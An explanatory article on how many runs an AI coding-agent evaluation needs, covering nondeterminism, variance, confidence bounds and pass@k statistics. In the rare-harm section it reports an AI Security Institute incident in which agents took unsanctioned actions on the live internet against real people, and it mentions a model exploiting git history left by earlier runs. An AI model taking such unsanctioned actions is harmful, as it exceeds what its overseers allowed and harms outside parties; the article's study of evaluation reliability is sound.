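# How many runs an AI agent evaluation needs, and when agreement among a few runs is evidence

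## What does it mean to say that a few agent runs converged?

A coding agent is a program in which a large language model does software work. The model reads and edits files, runs commands and uses the results to choose its next step. The part of the program called the harness (many papers say "scaffold") gives the model its tools, manages the text it receives and stops it. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats any evaluation of "an agent" as an evaluation of the harness and the model together.

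Researchers evaluate agents on tasks, each with a fixed starting point and a fixed criterion of success. A run is one complete attempt at a task from a clean start. The configuration is the model, harness, prompt, settings and environment, which the experimenter holds constant from run to run. Scoring is usually automatic. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 tasks drawn from real issue reports in Python projects, a program runs the project's tests on the code as the agent left it. The run succeeds only if the tests that used to fail now pass and the agent has not broken any others. The main reported result is usually pass@1, the chance that a single run solves a task, averaged over the benchmark's tasks.

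*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) observes that most papers estimate pass@1 from one run per task, although rerunning the same configuration can change the score by several percentage points. More careful studies repeat each task three or five times. When the repeats give similar results, researchers tend to write that the runs "converged", or that the result is stable or consistent. This is a convergence claim, a statement that several runs, models or methods gave the same result, offered as evidence for something. Researchers often don't specify what the agreement is evidence for.

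Take a small case. A shop's billing program crashes when it prints invoices for some customers, and the error message contains the name of the function that was running at the time, `format_address`. An experimenter hands the bug to an agent three times, each time with a fresh copy of the code. All three runs edit `format_address`. One adds a check for a missing postcode, another substitutes an empty string, and the last rewrites half the function. Already the word "converged" needs a qualifier, since the runs agree on the function and disagree on the patch. But grant the agreement. Someone might use it to support any of four claims:

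- Behaviour: the agent usually edits `format_address` when it gets this task.
- Score: the agent's average success rate is now known.
- Comparison: the agent is better than some other agent.
- Correctness: the bug is in `format_address`, and the edit fixes it.

Behaviour, score and comparison are facts about agents, and an experimenter with enough money could settle them by running the agents more often. Correctness depends on the billing program, where the bug's location was fixed before the agent started.

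The same data can support one claim about agents much more strongly than another. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks and computed a reliability coefficient for different kinds of ranking. The coefficient is the variance from lasting differences between the things ranked, as a share of that variance plus the variance from noise that can reorder them, so 1 means a ranking free of noise. It was between 0.94 and 0.99 for complete agents, each a model in its particular harness. For models regardless of harness, it ranged from 0.15 to 0.84, so a leaderboard that is a good guide to the best agent can still be a poor guide to the best model.

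### Behaviour, and why the runs must be independent

Three matching runs are decent evidence that a behaviour isn't rare, but they don't show that the agent always does it. If the agent edited `format_address` in only 20 percent of its runs, all three runs would include the edit just 0.8 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), so the experimenter can reasonably conclude that the edit isn't rare. But an agent that makes the edit in 70 percent of its runs will still make it in all three about a third of the time.

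Multiplying chances like this assumes that the runs are independent, meaning that someone who already knows the task and the configuration learns nothing about the next run from how one run ended. In Anthropic's example, an agent that passes a task 75 percent of the time passes three runs in a row 42 percent of the time. If the second and third runs copied the first, that figure would be 75 percent, and three runs would give no more information than one. Anthropic's engineers found something close to this when Claude gained an advantage on some tasks by reading the git history (the project's record of changes) left by earlier runs. A shortage of memory on a shared machine can also make several runs fail together.

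Runs of the same task also resemble one another simply because an easy task is easy every time. Five runs on each of 50 tasks give 250 results, but these are not independent when used to draw conclusions about tasks in general. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) gives the correction. With R runs per task and a correlation ρ between runs of the same task, treating the results as independent understates the variance by a factor of 1 + (R − 1)ρ. If ρ is 0.5, the factor is 3, and the 250 results provide about as much information as 83 independent ones.

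### Score, standard error and confidence interval

Three runs on one bug give almost no information about an agent's average score over hundreds of tasks. An experimenter can also know the average well and still be unable to predict what the agent will do with a given bug. *SWE-agent* (2024), the paper behind an early coding agent, reports six runs of one configuration on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks. The scores ranged from 17.33 to 18.67 percent, with an average of 17.94 and a standard deviation of about half a point. The average had converged, but results on individual tasks still varied between runs. The agent solved 98 tasks in at least one of the six runs, while a typical run solved only about 54, so on those 98 tasks it succeeded slightly more than half the time.

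The standard error measures how far an average of several runs typically lies from the true average. It equals the run-to-run standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, so for these six runs it is 0.5 divided by √6, or about 0.2 points. Halving it would take four times as many runs, or 24. The standard error is used to calculate a 95 percent confidence interval, a range computed by a method that captures the true value in 95 percent of repeated studies. Here the interval extends from about 17.4 to 18.5 percent. It applies to further runs on the same 300 tasks, and a different set of tasks could give a very different average.

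In a second, more technical sense, runs converge when statistics such as the average score settle as more runs are added. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommends that researchers justify their number of repetitions, for instance by checking that descriptive statistics converge. A stable running average is some reassurance, but each new run tends to move the average less even when scores vary as much as before. If an eleventh run scores 3 points away from the average of the first ten, the average moves by only 0.27 points. The standard error is a safer guide because it accounts for the spread of the individual runs.

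### Comparison and statistical power

A claim that one agent beats another depends on the difference between two noisy scores. In an example from Jarmak's own work, described in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), one configuration led another by 0.054 on a family of five tasks, with an advantage of 0.300 on a single task. When she ran each configuration three times, the lead shrank to 0.0035, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.0005 to 0.0074, which includes zero. The two configurations now scored the same on the task that had shown the large advantage. One unusually low score in the original comparison had produced the apparent lead.

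The opposite mistake is to run two agents a few times, see similar scores and conclude that they are equally good. The strength of that conclusion depends on statistical power, the chance that a study detects a difference of a given size if the difference exists. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that detecting a gain of 2 points in pass@1 takes about 9 runs, and a gain of 1 point about 36. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed because random error in the average score shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. Their figures match the usual formula for 80 percent power and a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points. With three runs of each agent, the same formula gives a little over one chance in three of detecting a real 2-point gain, so two agents that "converged" on the same score in such a study may well differ.

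Current papers still conflate these claims. *SWE-Doctor* (2026) compares an agent that writes tests to reproduce a bug before repairing it with two other agents, over five runs on 50 issues. The paper calls the agent's effectiveness stable and its variability the lowest because its standard deviation was 2.0 points, against 2.2 and 3.4 for the others. On 50 issues, 2 points is one issue. Five runs also give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. If scores are roughly bell-shaped, a measured 2.0 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 1.2 to 5.7. The paper has better evidence that its agent solves more issues. Over the five runs, it solved 70 percent of them at least once, 8 and 12 points more than the other two agents. Single runs are even less reliable for ranking. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), which compared four models, evaluations with one run per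 question changed the models' order 29.3 percent of the time.

### Correctness

In the billing example, suppose the customer records do contain postcodes, but another function, `load_customer`, loses them when it reads the records. `format_address` crashes because it receives incomplete data. All three edits stop the crash, but the invoices go out without postcodes.

Agreement among runs is evidence that their answer is right only to the extent that they are more likely to agree on it when it is right than when it is wrong. Here the error message would have led the agent to `format_address` in either case. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that three runs would all edit that function if the bug is there, and an 80 percent chance if it is elsewhere. A reader who started at 50 percent confidence that the bug is there should then move to 53 percent. Thirty more runs would leave little doubt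 that the agent tends to edit that function, but would add little evidence about where the bug is. Agreement is stronger evidence on tasks where wrong answers vary from run to run and right answers don't. But the runs' agreement alone can't distinguish a correct consensus from a wrong one, in which most or all runs give the same incorrect answer.

Editing a plausible place in the code is a particularly weak sign of success. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) compared the places that agents edited with the places that the known fixes changed, and the most common pattern was editing the right file but the wrong function. On SWE-bench Verified, 35 to 40 percent of failed runs missed the right file, so the other 60 to 65 percent failed despite finding it. Agents can also finish consistently without solving the task. Jarmak cites a set of 1,750 runs on 50 tasks in which one model submitted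 a patch every time, but only 44 percent of its patches passed the tests.

Agreement among runs doesn't show that their answer is correct. That requires a check from outside the runs, usually tests. The tests can also be wrong, and repeating the runs won't reveal their errors. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 at first scored 42 percent on CORE-Bench, a benchmark about reproducing published research, partly because the scoring program rejected "96.12" when the reference answer was "96.124991…". After a researcher fixed such faults and switched to a less restrictive harness, the score was 95 percent. Under the old scoring, repeated runs would have kept producing scores near 42 percent.

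### Why small samples persuade

People have long been tempted to trust small samples, such as three matching runs. For *Belief in the law of small numbers*, Tversky and Kahneman (1971) surveyed people at meetings of the Mathematical Psychology Group and the American Psychological Association. They asked respondents to imagine having tested 20 subjects and found a significant effect in line with their theory (z = 2.23, meaning that the effect was 2.23 times its standard error). Respondents then estimated the probability that 10 more subjects, analyzed alone, would give a significant result on a one-sided test.

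The median answer was 85 percent. A reasonable answer is 48 percent, and only 9 of the 84 respondents gave answers between 40 and 60 percent. The square-root rule explains the lower figure. If the true effect is exactly as large as it looked the first time, a sample half the size should give a z of 2.23 divided by √2, or about 1.58, which is just below the significance threshold of 1.645. The second study is therefore slightly more likely to fall short of significance than to reach it.

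Another question was about a doctoral student with a surprising result from 40 animals. Most respondents wanted a replication, and the median recommendation was 20 animals, which gives the student only a slightly better than even chance of success. The respondents then learned that the replication's result was in the same direction but not statistically significant. The largest group, 30 people, advised the student to look for an explanation of the difference between the two groups of animals. The difference was well within chance, so it needed no explanation. An engineer who sees a fourth run edit a different function and searches the prompt for the cause may be making the same mistake.

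Tversky and Kahneman traced these answers to the belief that any sample, however small, should resemble the population it came from, and so should resemble other samples from it. The paper's example of five infants choosing between two toys is close to the agent case. If four of the five chose the same toy, many psychologists would start to believe in a real preference. But if the infants had no preference, a split at least that lopsided would still occur three times in eight.

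The questionnaire was small and its respondents were whoever happened to fill it in, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. But Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017), in *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, found the same bias when they gave participants incentives to answer well. Participants overestimated how often short sequences of coin flips come out balanced. They also underestimated how closely large samples follow the true odds. People who think this way will trust three agent runs too much and undervalue running a hundred.

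Training does not seem to correct this intuition. The mathematical psychologists did about as badly as the rest, and machine learning researchers have since had the same problem. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that researchers in deep reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, found comparisons based on a few runs per task so unreliable that interval estimates became the recommended practice. Tversky and Kahneman doubted that anyone could unlearn the intuition. They advised researchers to calculate a study's power before running it and to publish confidence limits with the result.

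## Why do identical runs of a coding agent end differently, and by how much?

To calculate a study's power, a researcher needs to know how much the score of one unchanged configuration varies from run to run. The variation starts with small differences in the words the model generates, the servers' arithmetic or the tools' output, any of which can change the rest of the run.

### How two identical runs come apart

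A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A program called the decoder then usually draws one token at random according to those probabilities. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a simplified example of a customer-service agent that has a 64 percent chance of looking up the order next, a 20 percent chance of escalating the case, a 14 percent chance of asking for clarification and a 2 percent chance of refusing. Two runs of this agent would take the same action less than half the time.

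A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Halving it in this example raises the chance of looking up the order to 87 percent. At temperature 0 the decoder skips the draw and always takes the token with the highest score, so two runs should produce the same text. In practice they often don't, because of rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a sum. With three digits of precision, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a difference in the last digit can change which one is chosen, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains.

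*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes the changing order of additions to batching. A server handles requests from many users together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. The text of a run can therefore depend on how busy the server was. The paper rejects the common explanation that the order changes because a graphics chip's many cores work in parallel and finish unpredictably, since repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip gives exactly the same result each time.

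The company's engineers asked a model 1,000 times, at temperature 0, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman", and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The responses diverged further after that, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. When the engineers made the server add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate speed test, the fix raised the time for 1,000 short answers from 26 to 42 seconds.

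Changing the batch doesn't always change the output. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test of one prompt under five batch conditions, and only one condition changed the text, starting at token 58. But users of a hosted model usually can't control the batch, and they may not be able to set the temperature either. Anthropic tells users of Claude Fable 5.2 to omit the temperature setting, and its servers reject some values.

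Fixing the random seed, the number that determines the decoder's draws, can make the draws repeatable, but Hydari and Iqbal point out that it can't keep a web page unchanged or prevent a tool from timing out. A test suite that finishes just within its time limit in one run may exceed it in the next. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* mentions that pass rates seem to vary with the time of day, probably because the model's servers respond more slowly in heavy traffic, though Anthropic hasn't measured this effect.

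Each token and tool result then becomes part of the context from which the model computes everything that follows. Bjarnason and colleagues give an example from Django, a Python web framework. The task is to let programs loop directly over the pages of a `Paginator`, which splits long lists into pages. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. At token 94, one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". No tool had returned anything yet, so the difference almost certainly came from the server's arithmetic.

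In the run that began with "search", the agent guessed the file's path and looked only there. It had the right file but inserted the new method in the wrong place, broke the syntax and failed. In the other run, the agent searched a whole directory, examined the code more carefully and succeeded. One pair of runs can't prove that the choice of verb decided the outcome, because much else differed afterwards. To test that, an experimenter would have to restart the agent many times from each version of token 94 and compare the success rates.

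Early splits like this one were typical, and temperature 0 delayed them by a few dozen tokens. For the model DeepSWE-preview in one harness, two runs first differed at a median of token 5 at the usual temperature and token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, the medians were token 9 and token 32.

Many divergences between runs probably don't change the result. *WatchPoint* (2026) evaluated web-development agents at temperature 0 with and without feedback from a simulated user. The feedback started only after a failed first attempt, so the first attempts were effectively two runs of the same configuration. Of 980 tasks, 113 (11.5 percent) passed in one run and failed in the other. With another model, 104 of 820 did (12.7 percent). Most pairs of runs therefore reached the same verdict, and if they diverged as early as the runs in the Bjarnason study, the divergence usually didn't change the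 result.

### How far the scores spread

Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models in two harnesses, at temperature 0 and at the temperature each model's developers suggest. Each of the 12 configurations attempted all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. One harness, nano-agent, is the researchers' own minimal program. The other, R2E-Gym, has more features, and DeepSWE-preview's developers used it to train that model. The table gives the average score over the ten passes, in percent, and the standard deviation between passes, in percentage points.

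| Model and harness | Suggested temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The gap between a configuration's best and worst pass ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. These standard deviations would produce gaps of about that size, since the highest and lowest of ten draws from a bell-shaped distribution are usually about three standard deviations apart. The gap tends to grow as a study adds passes but the standard deviation doesn't, so the standard deviation is better to apply to other studies. The median standard deviation here was 1.5 points, which means two single passes of the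 same agent will differ by more than 2 points about a third of the time.

Temperature 0 didn't reduce the spread for any of the six combinations, and for four of them the spread was larger. Ten passes determine a standard deviation only to within about a quarter of its value, so the increases may be chance. But temperature 0 didn't make the scores repeatable, and it lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points in one harness and 15 in the other. An experimenter who chooses temperature 0 to get repeatable scores may therefore evaluate a weaker agent than the one people use.

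These figures come from three open-weight models, none of which averaged above 64 percent. Both harnesses kept the whole history of a run in the context, while many commercial agents shorten or summarise it. Jarmak warns that the 2.2-to-6.0-point range is not universal and recommends estimating the spread on one's own setup before treating a difference of that size as an improvement.

### Why 500 tasks don't average the noise away

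A score based on 500 tasks still moves by 1.5 points between runs, and the amount of noise depends on how reliably the agent solves each task. If the agent solves a task with probability p, and a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average result is p. A success lies 1 − p above that average and a failure lies p below it, so the variance, which is the average squared distance from the average, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p). This is zero for a task the agent always or never solves, 0.09 for one it solves 90 percent of the time, and 0.25, the maximum, for one it solves half the time.

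The benchmark score is the average of N such results. If they are independent, their variances add up, and dividing the total score by N divides its variance by N². This gives:

run-to-run standard deviation = √(mean of p(1 − p) ÷ N)

With a mean per-task variance of 0.11 and 500 tasks, the standard deviation of the score is √(0.11/500), or about 1.5 percentage points. An agent would have that mean variance if, for example, it had an even chance of solving each of 44 percent of the tasks and always got the same result on the rest. Halving the standard deviation would take 2,000 tasks of the same kind, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. With only 50 tasks, it would be 4.7 points.

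The value of 0.11 is inferred from the median spread in the Bjarnason study, so it needs a check against other data. Two independent runs of a task disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), because either run can be the one that succeeds. Half the share of tasks on which two passes disagree therefore estimates the mean of p(1 − p). *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) ran three models twice on SWE-bench Pro, a related benchmark, and the two passes agreed on 84, 80 and 88 percent of the tasks, which gives estimates of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.06. The disagreements in *WatchPoint* also give about 0.06. On a 500-task benchmark, these values would produce standard deviations of 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points, slightly below the Bjarnason figure.

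Most of the noise comes from borderline tasks, which the agent passes in some runs and fails in others. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one configuration five times on 32 test cases. The agent passed 15 of them every time and failed one every time, so all the observed variation in passing came from the other 16. An agent's results can also vary little because it almost always fails. In *SWE-NFI* (2026), a benchmark about improving qualities of code such as speed, one agent's improvement score was exactly zero in all five runs. Very good agents also have steady pass rates, because the variance on each task is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of passing, and this is small when p is near 0 or 1. If an agent averages 95 percent, the mean of p(1 − p) can't exceed 0.95 × 0.05, so the standard deviation of its pass rate on 500 independent tasks must be below 1 percentage point.

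The independence assumption fails when one task affects the next. In *EvoWeb* (2026), an agent handles ten successive requests on the same web application, and its code and conversation carry over. An early mistake can spoil several later results, which makes the total score vary more than the formula predicts.

### Two successes and one failure

A score on a single task isn't averaged with scores on other tasks, so it can vary between runs as widely as the scale allows. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to rediscover the findings of published machine learning papers. The agent receives a research question, designs and runs its own experiments, and writes a conclusion. Its score, from 0 to 100, combines the share of its claims that match the paper's findings with the share of those findings that it recovered. Each agent ran each task three times. On a task called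 Awareness Detection, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code scored 66.7 ± 47.1.

These numbers fit two complete successes and one complete failure, with scores of 100, 100 and 0. Those scores have an average of 66.7 and a population standard deviation of 47.1. No other three scores on this scale with the same average are spread as widely. The population formula divides by the number of runs. The formula more often used for samples divides by one less than the number of runs, and would give 57.7. Another agent's result on the Neural Collapse task, 33.3 ± 47.1, also fits the population formula, with one success and two failures. *EvoWeb* also reports population standard deviations over three runs.

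Two successes in three runs are weak evidence about how often Claude Code succeeds at this task. The 95 percent confidence interval for its chance of success is about 9 to 99 percent. The 47.1 is not a margin of error for the average of 66.7, since adding the two gives 113.8, and the scale ends at 100.

The average over many tasks varies much less than the score on a single task. Claude Code scored 46.7 ± 23.4 over the benchmark's 30 core tasks. If 23.4 is the typical spread on one task, the 30-task average would vary by about 4 points from one pass to the next (23.4/√30).

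### What more runs can't average out

Averaging over more runs reduces random variation, because lucky and unlucky results cancel, but it doesn't remove the effect of a setting that pushes every run in the same direction. Anthropic's engineers found such a setting when they ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Their scores didn't match the official leaderboard, and up to 6 percent of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system shut down the agent's working environment as soon as it exceeded that amount, while the leaderboard's system let it go over briefly.

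The engineers then ran the same Claude model, with the same harness and tasks, under six resource limits. The success rate was 6 points higher with no limit than with strict enforcement (p < 0.01, meaning chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1 percent of the time). Raising the limit to three times the recommended amount cut infrastructure errors from 5.8 to 2.1 percent, but success rates changed no more than chance could explain, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Removing the limit cut errors by only another 1.6 points, but success rose by almost 4 points.

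The rise is too large for fewer crashes to explain, and the engineers attribute it to approaches that work only with plenty of memory. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing many data-science packages. If the memory limit is tight, the agent runs out of memory during the installation, before writing any of its solution.

If the run-to-run standard deviation on this benchmark were also 1.5 points, a hundred passes under the strict limit would reduce the standard error to 0.15 points, but the average would still be 6 points below the score without a limit. Both averages would be correct for their own configurations, so comparing two agents is misleading when one ran under a stricter limit than the other. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points in a test with ten runs on each of 227 problems. Changing the harness can matter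 far more. Devstral-2 averaged 63.5 percent in nano-agent and 34.9 percent in R2E-Gym.

Experimenters can make some shared influences vary randomly between runs. If server traffic affects scores, five runs on the same afternoon may agree closely because they all ran under the same traffic. Spreading them over several days, as Anthropic recommends for public coding benchmarks, lets the traffic vary, so its effect shows up in the standard deviation and starts to average out. Spreading out the runs doesn't help with a memory limit that is the same every day, so the experimenter has to report the limit and apply it to every agent in the comparison.

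## How many agreeing runs show that an agent always or never does something?

No number of agreeing runs can prove that an agent always does something, because the next run may be the exception. An experimenter can only rule out low rates, and three runs rule out very little. The agent in the earlier example, which edits `format_address` in 70 percent of its runs, will do so three times in a row 34 percent of the time. If it edits `load_customer` in all its other runs, it will do that three times in a row 2.7 percent of the time (0.3³). So three runs will agree 37 percent of the time, and five runs 17 percent of the time, even though the agent is far from consistent.

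### The lowest rate that unanimous runs leave possible

Let p be the agent's true rate of doing something. The chance that it does so in all of n independent runs is pⁿ. If p is low, a unanimous result would be a surprising coincidence, and by convention "surprising" means a chance below 5 percent. The lowest rate that survives this test satisfies pⁿ = 0.05, which gives:

lower bound = 0.05^(1/n)

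This is the lower end of a one-sided 95 percent confidence interval. A two-sided interval starts lower because it allows for errors in both directions. For three runs, it starts at 29 percent instead of 37.

| Runs, all with the same result | True rate is at least | Rate of exceptions is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 63% |
| 5 | 55% | 45% |
| 10 | 74% | 26% |
| 20 | 86% | 14% |
| 59 | 95% | 5% |
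| 299 | 99% | 1% |

An agent that does the same thing in three runs may still do something else most of the time. An experimenter needs at least five matching runs to support the claim that the agent does it more than half the time. Supporting "at least 95 percent of the time" takes 59 matching runs of a single task, far more than the three or five that careful studies make.

An agent can also fail the test even though the claim is true of it. An agent that succeeds 98 percent of the time has only a 30 percent chance of completing 59 runs without a failure. If the experimenter decides in advance to allow one failure, the same claim requires 93 runs.

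### Behaviour that never appears

The last column of the table also covers a behaviour that no run showed. If an agent does something harmful in a share q of its runs, the probability that none of n runs shows it is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives an upper bound on q of 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 20 runs or more, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. If 100 runs show no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 percent.

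An agent that fails every run of a task may still be able to solve it. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted each of 128 tasks eight times and failed all eight runs on 83 of them. Its success rate on any one of those 83 tasks could still be as high as 31 percent. If an agent solves a task one time in ten, it will fail all eight runs 43 percent of the time.

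A rare exception matters more when the behaviour is harmful. *Incident Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a cyber security challenge that AISI ran 122 times across several models in 2026. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. The models may well have differed, but if a single agent did this at the pooled rate of 8 percent, three runs would show no such action 77 percent of the time, and ten runs would show none 43 percent of the time. At that rate, AISI would have needed 36 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

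Many harms that worry developers are much rarer than that. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a test of 520 prompts with no harmful output should change a reader's mind. If the reader starts out thinking that harm rates of 1 percent and 0.5 percent are equally likely, this result lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50 to 7 percent. If the two candidate rates are 0.1 and 0.05 percent, the same result lowers it only to 44 percent, because a test of that size would often produce no harmful output under either rate.

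Even a low upper bound on the harm rate can also allow a lot of harm when people use an agent heavily. After 299 clean runs, the harm rate could still be 1 percent, which would mean 100 harmful runs a day for an agent that runs 10,000 times a day. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs.

Repeated attempts raise the risk further, by an amount that depends on what the agent keeps after a failure. Some evaluators split a dangerous task into steps and start the agent from a prepared position at each one. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a task with four steps, each of which an agent failed ten times out of ten. They ask how many attempts at individual steps the agent could make before its chance of finishing the whole task might exceed 1 percent, at 97.5 percent confidence. The answer is at least 169 if every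 failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if it keeps the steps it has already passed. Both figures assume that the agent is no better at any step in real use than it was in the test, which the test can't establish.

### The chance that the next run agrees

A Bayesian calculation gives more encouraging numbers for the same runs. It starts with a prior, which is an assumption about how likely each possible success rate is before the experiment. A common choice is the uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. After n successes in n runs, the calculation weights each rate p by pⁿ, the probability of n successes in a row at that rate. The average rate under these weights is the probability that the next run succeeds, which equals (n + 1)/(n + 2). That is 80 percent after three successful runs, 86 percent after five and 92 percent after ten.

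The Bayesian figure of 80 percent is higher than the earlier 37 percent mostly because it is an average over all the rates that remain plausible, while 37 percent is the bottom of the plausible range. The Bayesian lower bound is 0.05^(1/(n + 1)), or 47 percent after three runs. The remaining 10-point difference comes from the uniform prior, which here has the same effect as one extra success.

The accuracy of the prediction depends on the prior. *Unsatz* (2026), a benchmark of scientific discovery, provides a check, because two agents attempted each of its 80 problems three times. When the first attempt succeeded, 49 of 70 later attempts also succeeded, or 70 percent, close to the 67 percent that the formula gives for n = 1. When the first attempt failed, 16 of 250 later attempts succeeded, or 6 percent, while the uniform prior would have predicted 33 percent. The agents' success rates were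 near zero on most of the problems, so a prior that treats all success rates as equally likely fit them badly. An experimenter with results from similar tasks can use them to choose a better prior. The lower bound needs no prior, so it is worth reporting even when people want a Bayesian prediction.

### Patterns found by reading the runs

All of these calculations assume that the experimenter decided what to count before looking at the runs. Often people decide afterward. For example, someone reads three runs, notices that the agent opened the README file first in all of them, and reports that it always starts there.

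But the reader would have reported many other patterns if they had appeared. Suppose an agent does each of 20 things in half of its runs, independently of the others. The chance that a particular one appears in all three runs is 12.5 percent. The chance that at least one of the 20 does is 93 percent, so the reader is very likely to find something the agent "always" does. With five runs the chance is still 47 percent, and with ten it is 2 percent.

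If the reader knew there were 20 candidate patterns, a simple correction would be to divide the 5 percent error allowance by 20. That would reduce the lower bound after three unanimous runs from 37 percent to 14 percent. But the reader can't make this correction in practice, because nobody keeps a list of the patterns they might have noticed. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues similarly warn that their own bounds must be recalculated if the evaluator chooses the steps or the passing rule after seeing results. The practical remedy is to write the pattern down and count how often it occurs in new runs, excluding the runs that suggested it.

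The same selection happens when researchers list the tasks that an agent "always" solves. An agent that solves a task 80 percent of the time will pass five runs in a row about a third of the time. In *AgentLens*, the agent passed 15 of 32 test cases in all five runs, but it would probably fail some of those 15 at least once in a longer series.

### pass@k and pass^k

Two statistics summarise this kind of consistency over a whole benchmark. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs solves a task, and pass^k is the chance that all k runs do, each averaged over the tasks. For a task that the agent solves with probability p, they equal 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pᵏ. Researchers don't know p, so they make m runs of each task, where m is at least k, and count the successes, c. They then work out what would happen if they picked k of those m runs at random:

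pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − C(m − c, k) ÷ C(m, k)

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) ÷ C(m, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, which is zero if b is larger than a. If an agent solved a task in 7 of 10 runs and k = 5, then 21 of the 252 ways to choose five runs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^5 is 8.3 percent. Raising 0.7 to the fifth power would give 16.8 percent. That method gives too high an estimate on average, because an observed success rate above the agent's true rate raises the fifth power by more than a rate equally far below lowers it.

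When a task is run exactly k times, its estimated pass^k can only be 0 or 1. In *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work with eight runs on each of 25 tasks, a Gemini model passed 19 tasks at least once in one setting but none of them all eight times. Its measured pass^8 was zero, although its true chance of passing some of those tasks eight times in a row was surely higher. *Bank-World* adds that pass^k predicts k new runs only if the runs are independent and use the same fixed configuration.

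Bjarnason and colleagues calculated both statistics from their ten passes over SWE-bench Verified. DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym harness solved 34.4 percent of tasks on a single attempt. With five attempts, it would solve 52.9 percent at least once, but only 15.5 percent all five times. The five attempts would therefore disagree on about 37 percent of tasks, with some succeeding and others failing.

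These figures also show how much the tasks differ in difficulty. If the agent had a 34.4 percent chance on every task, it would solve 88 percent of the tasks at least once in five attempts and 0.5 percent all five times. The actual gap between those two percentages is much smaller because the agent solves some tasks reliably and others hardly ever, so you can't calculate pass^5 from the average score.

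Devstral-2 in nano-agent was more consistent. It solved 63.5 percent of tasks on a single attempt, 76.2 percent at least once in five attempts, and 49.1 percent in all five. The harness mattered here too. Allowing five attempts instead of one raised the same model's score by 24.9 points in R2E-Gym at temperature 0, but by 12.7 points in nano-agent at the suggested temperature.

The gap also appears outside coding. In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) put 739 questions about a company's products to an agent, ten times each, and checked whether its searches found the documentation page that contained the answer. The agent found the page in 61.5 percent of runs. It found it at least once for 69.4 percent of the questions and all ten times for 50.9 percent. Finding the page doesn't guarantee a right answer, and the agent can sometimes answer correctly from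 another page. Gupta and colleagues therefore also compared the answers in pairs, and about a quarter of the pairs differed in substance. For example, the agent said in one run that production sandboxes can't be reset and in another that they can, "with caution". Such runs most often first diverged in the search plan, particularly in the number of searches the agent launched at the start.

That 50.9 percent is not directly comparable with Devstral-2's 49.1 percent, because an agent has more chances to fail in ten runs than in five. As k grows, pass^k falls and pass@k rises, so neither can be interpreted without knowing k.

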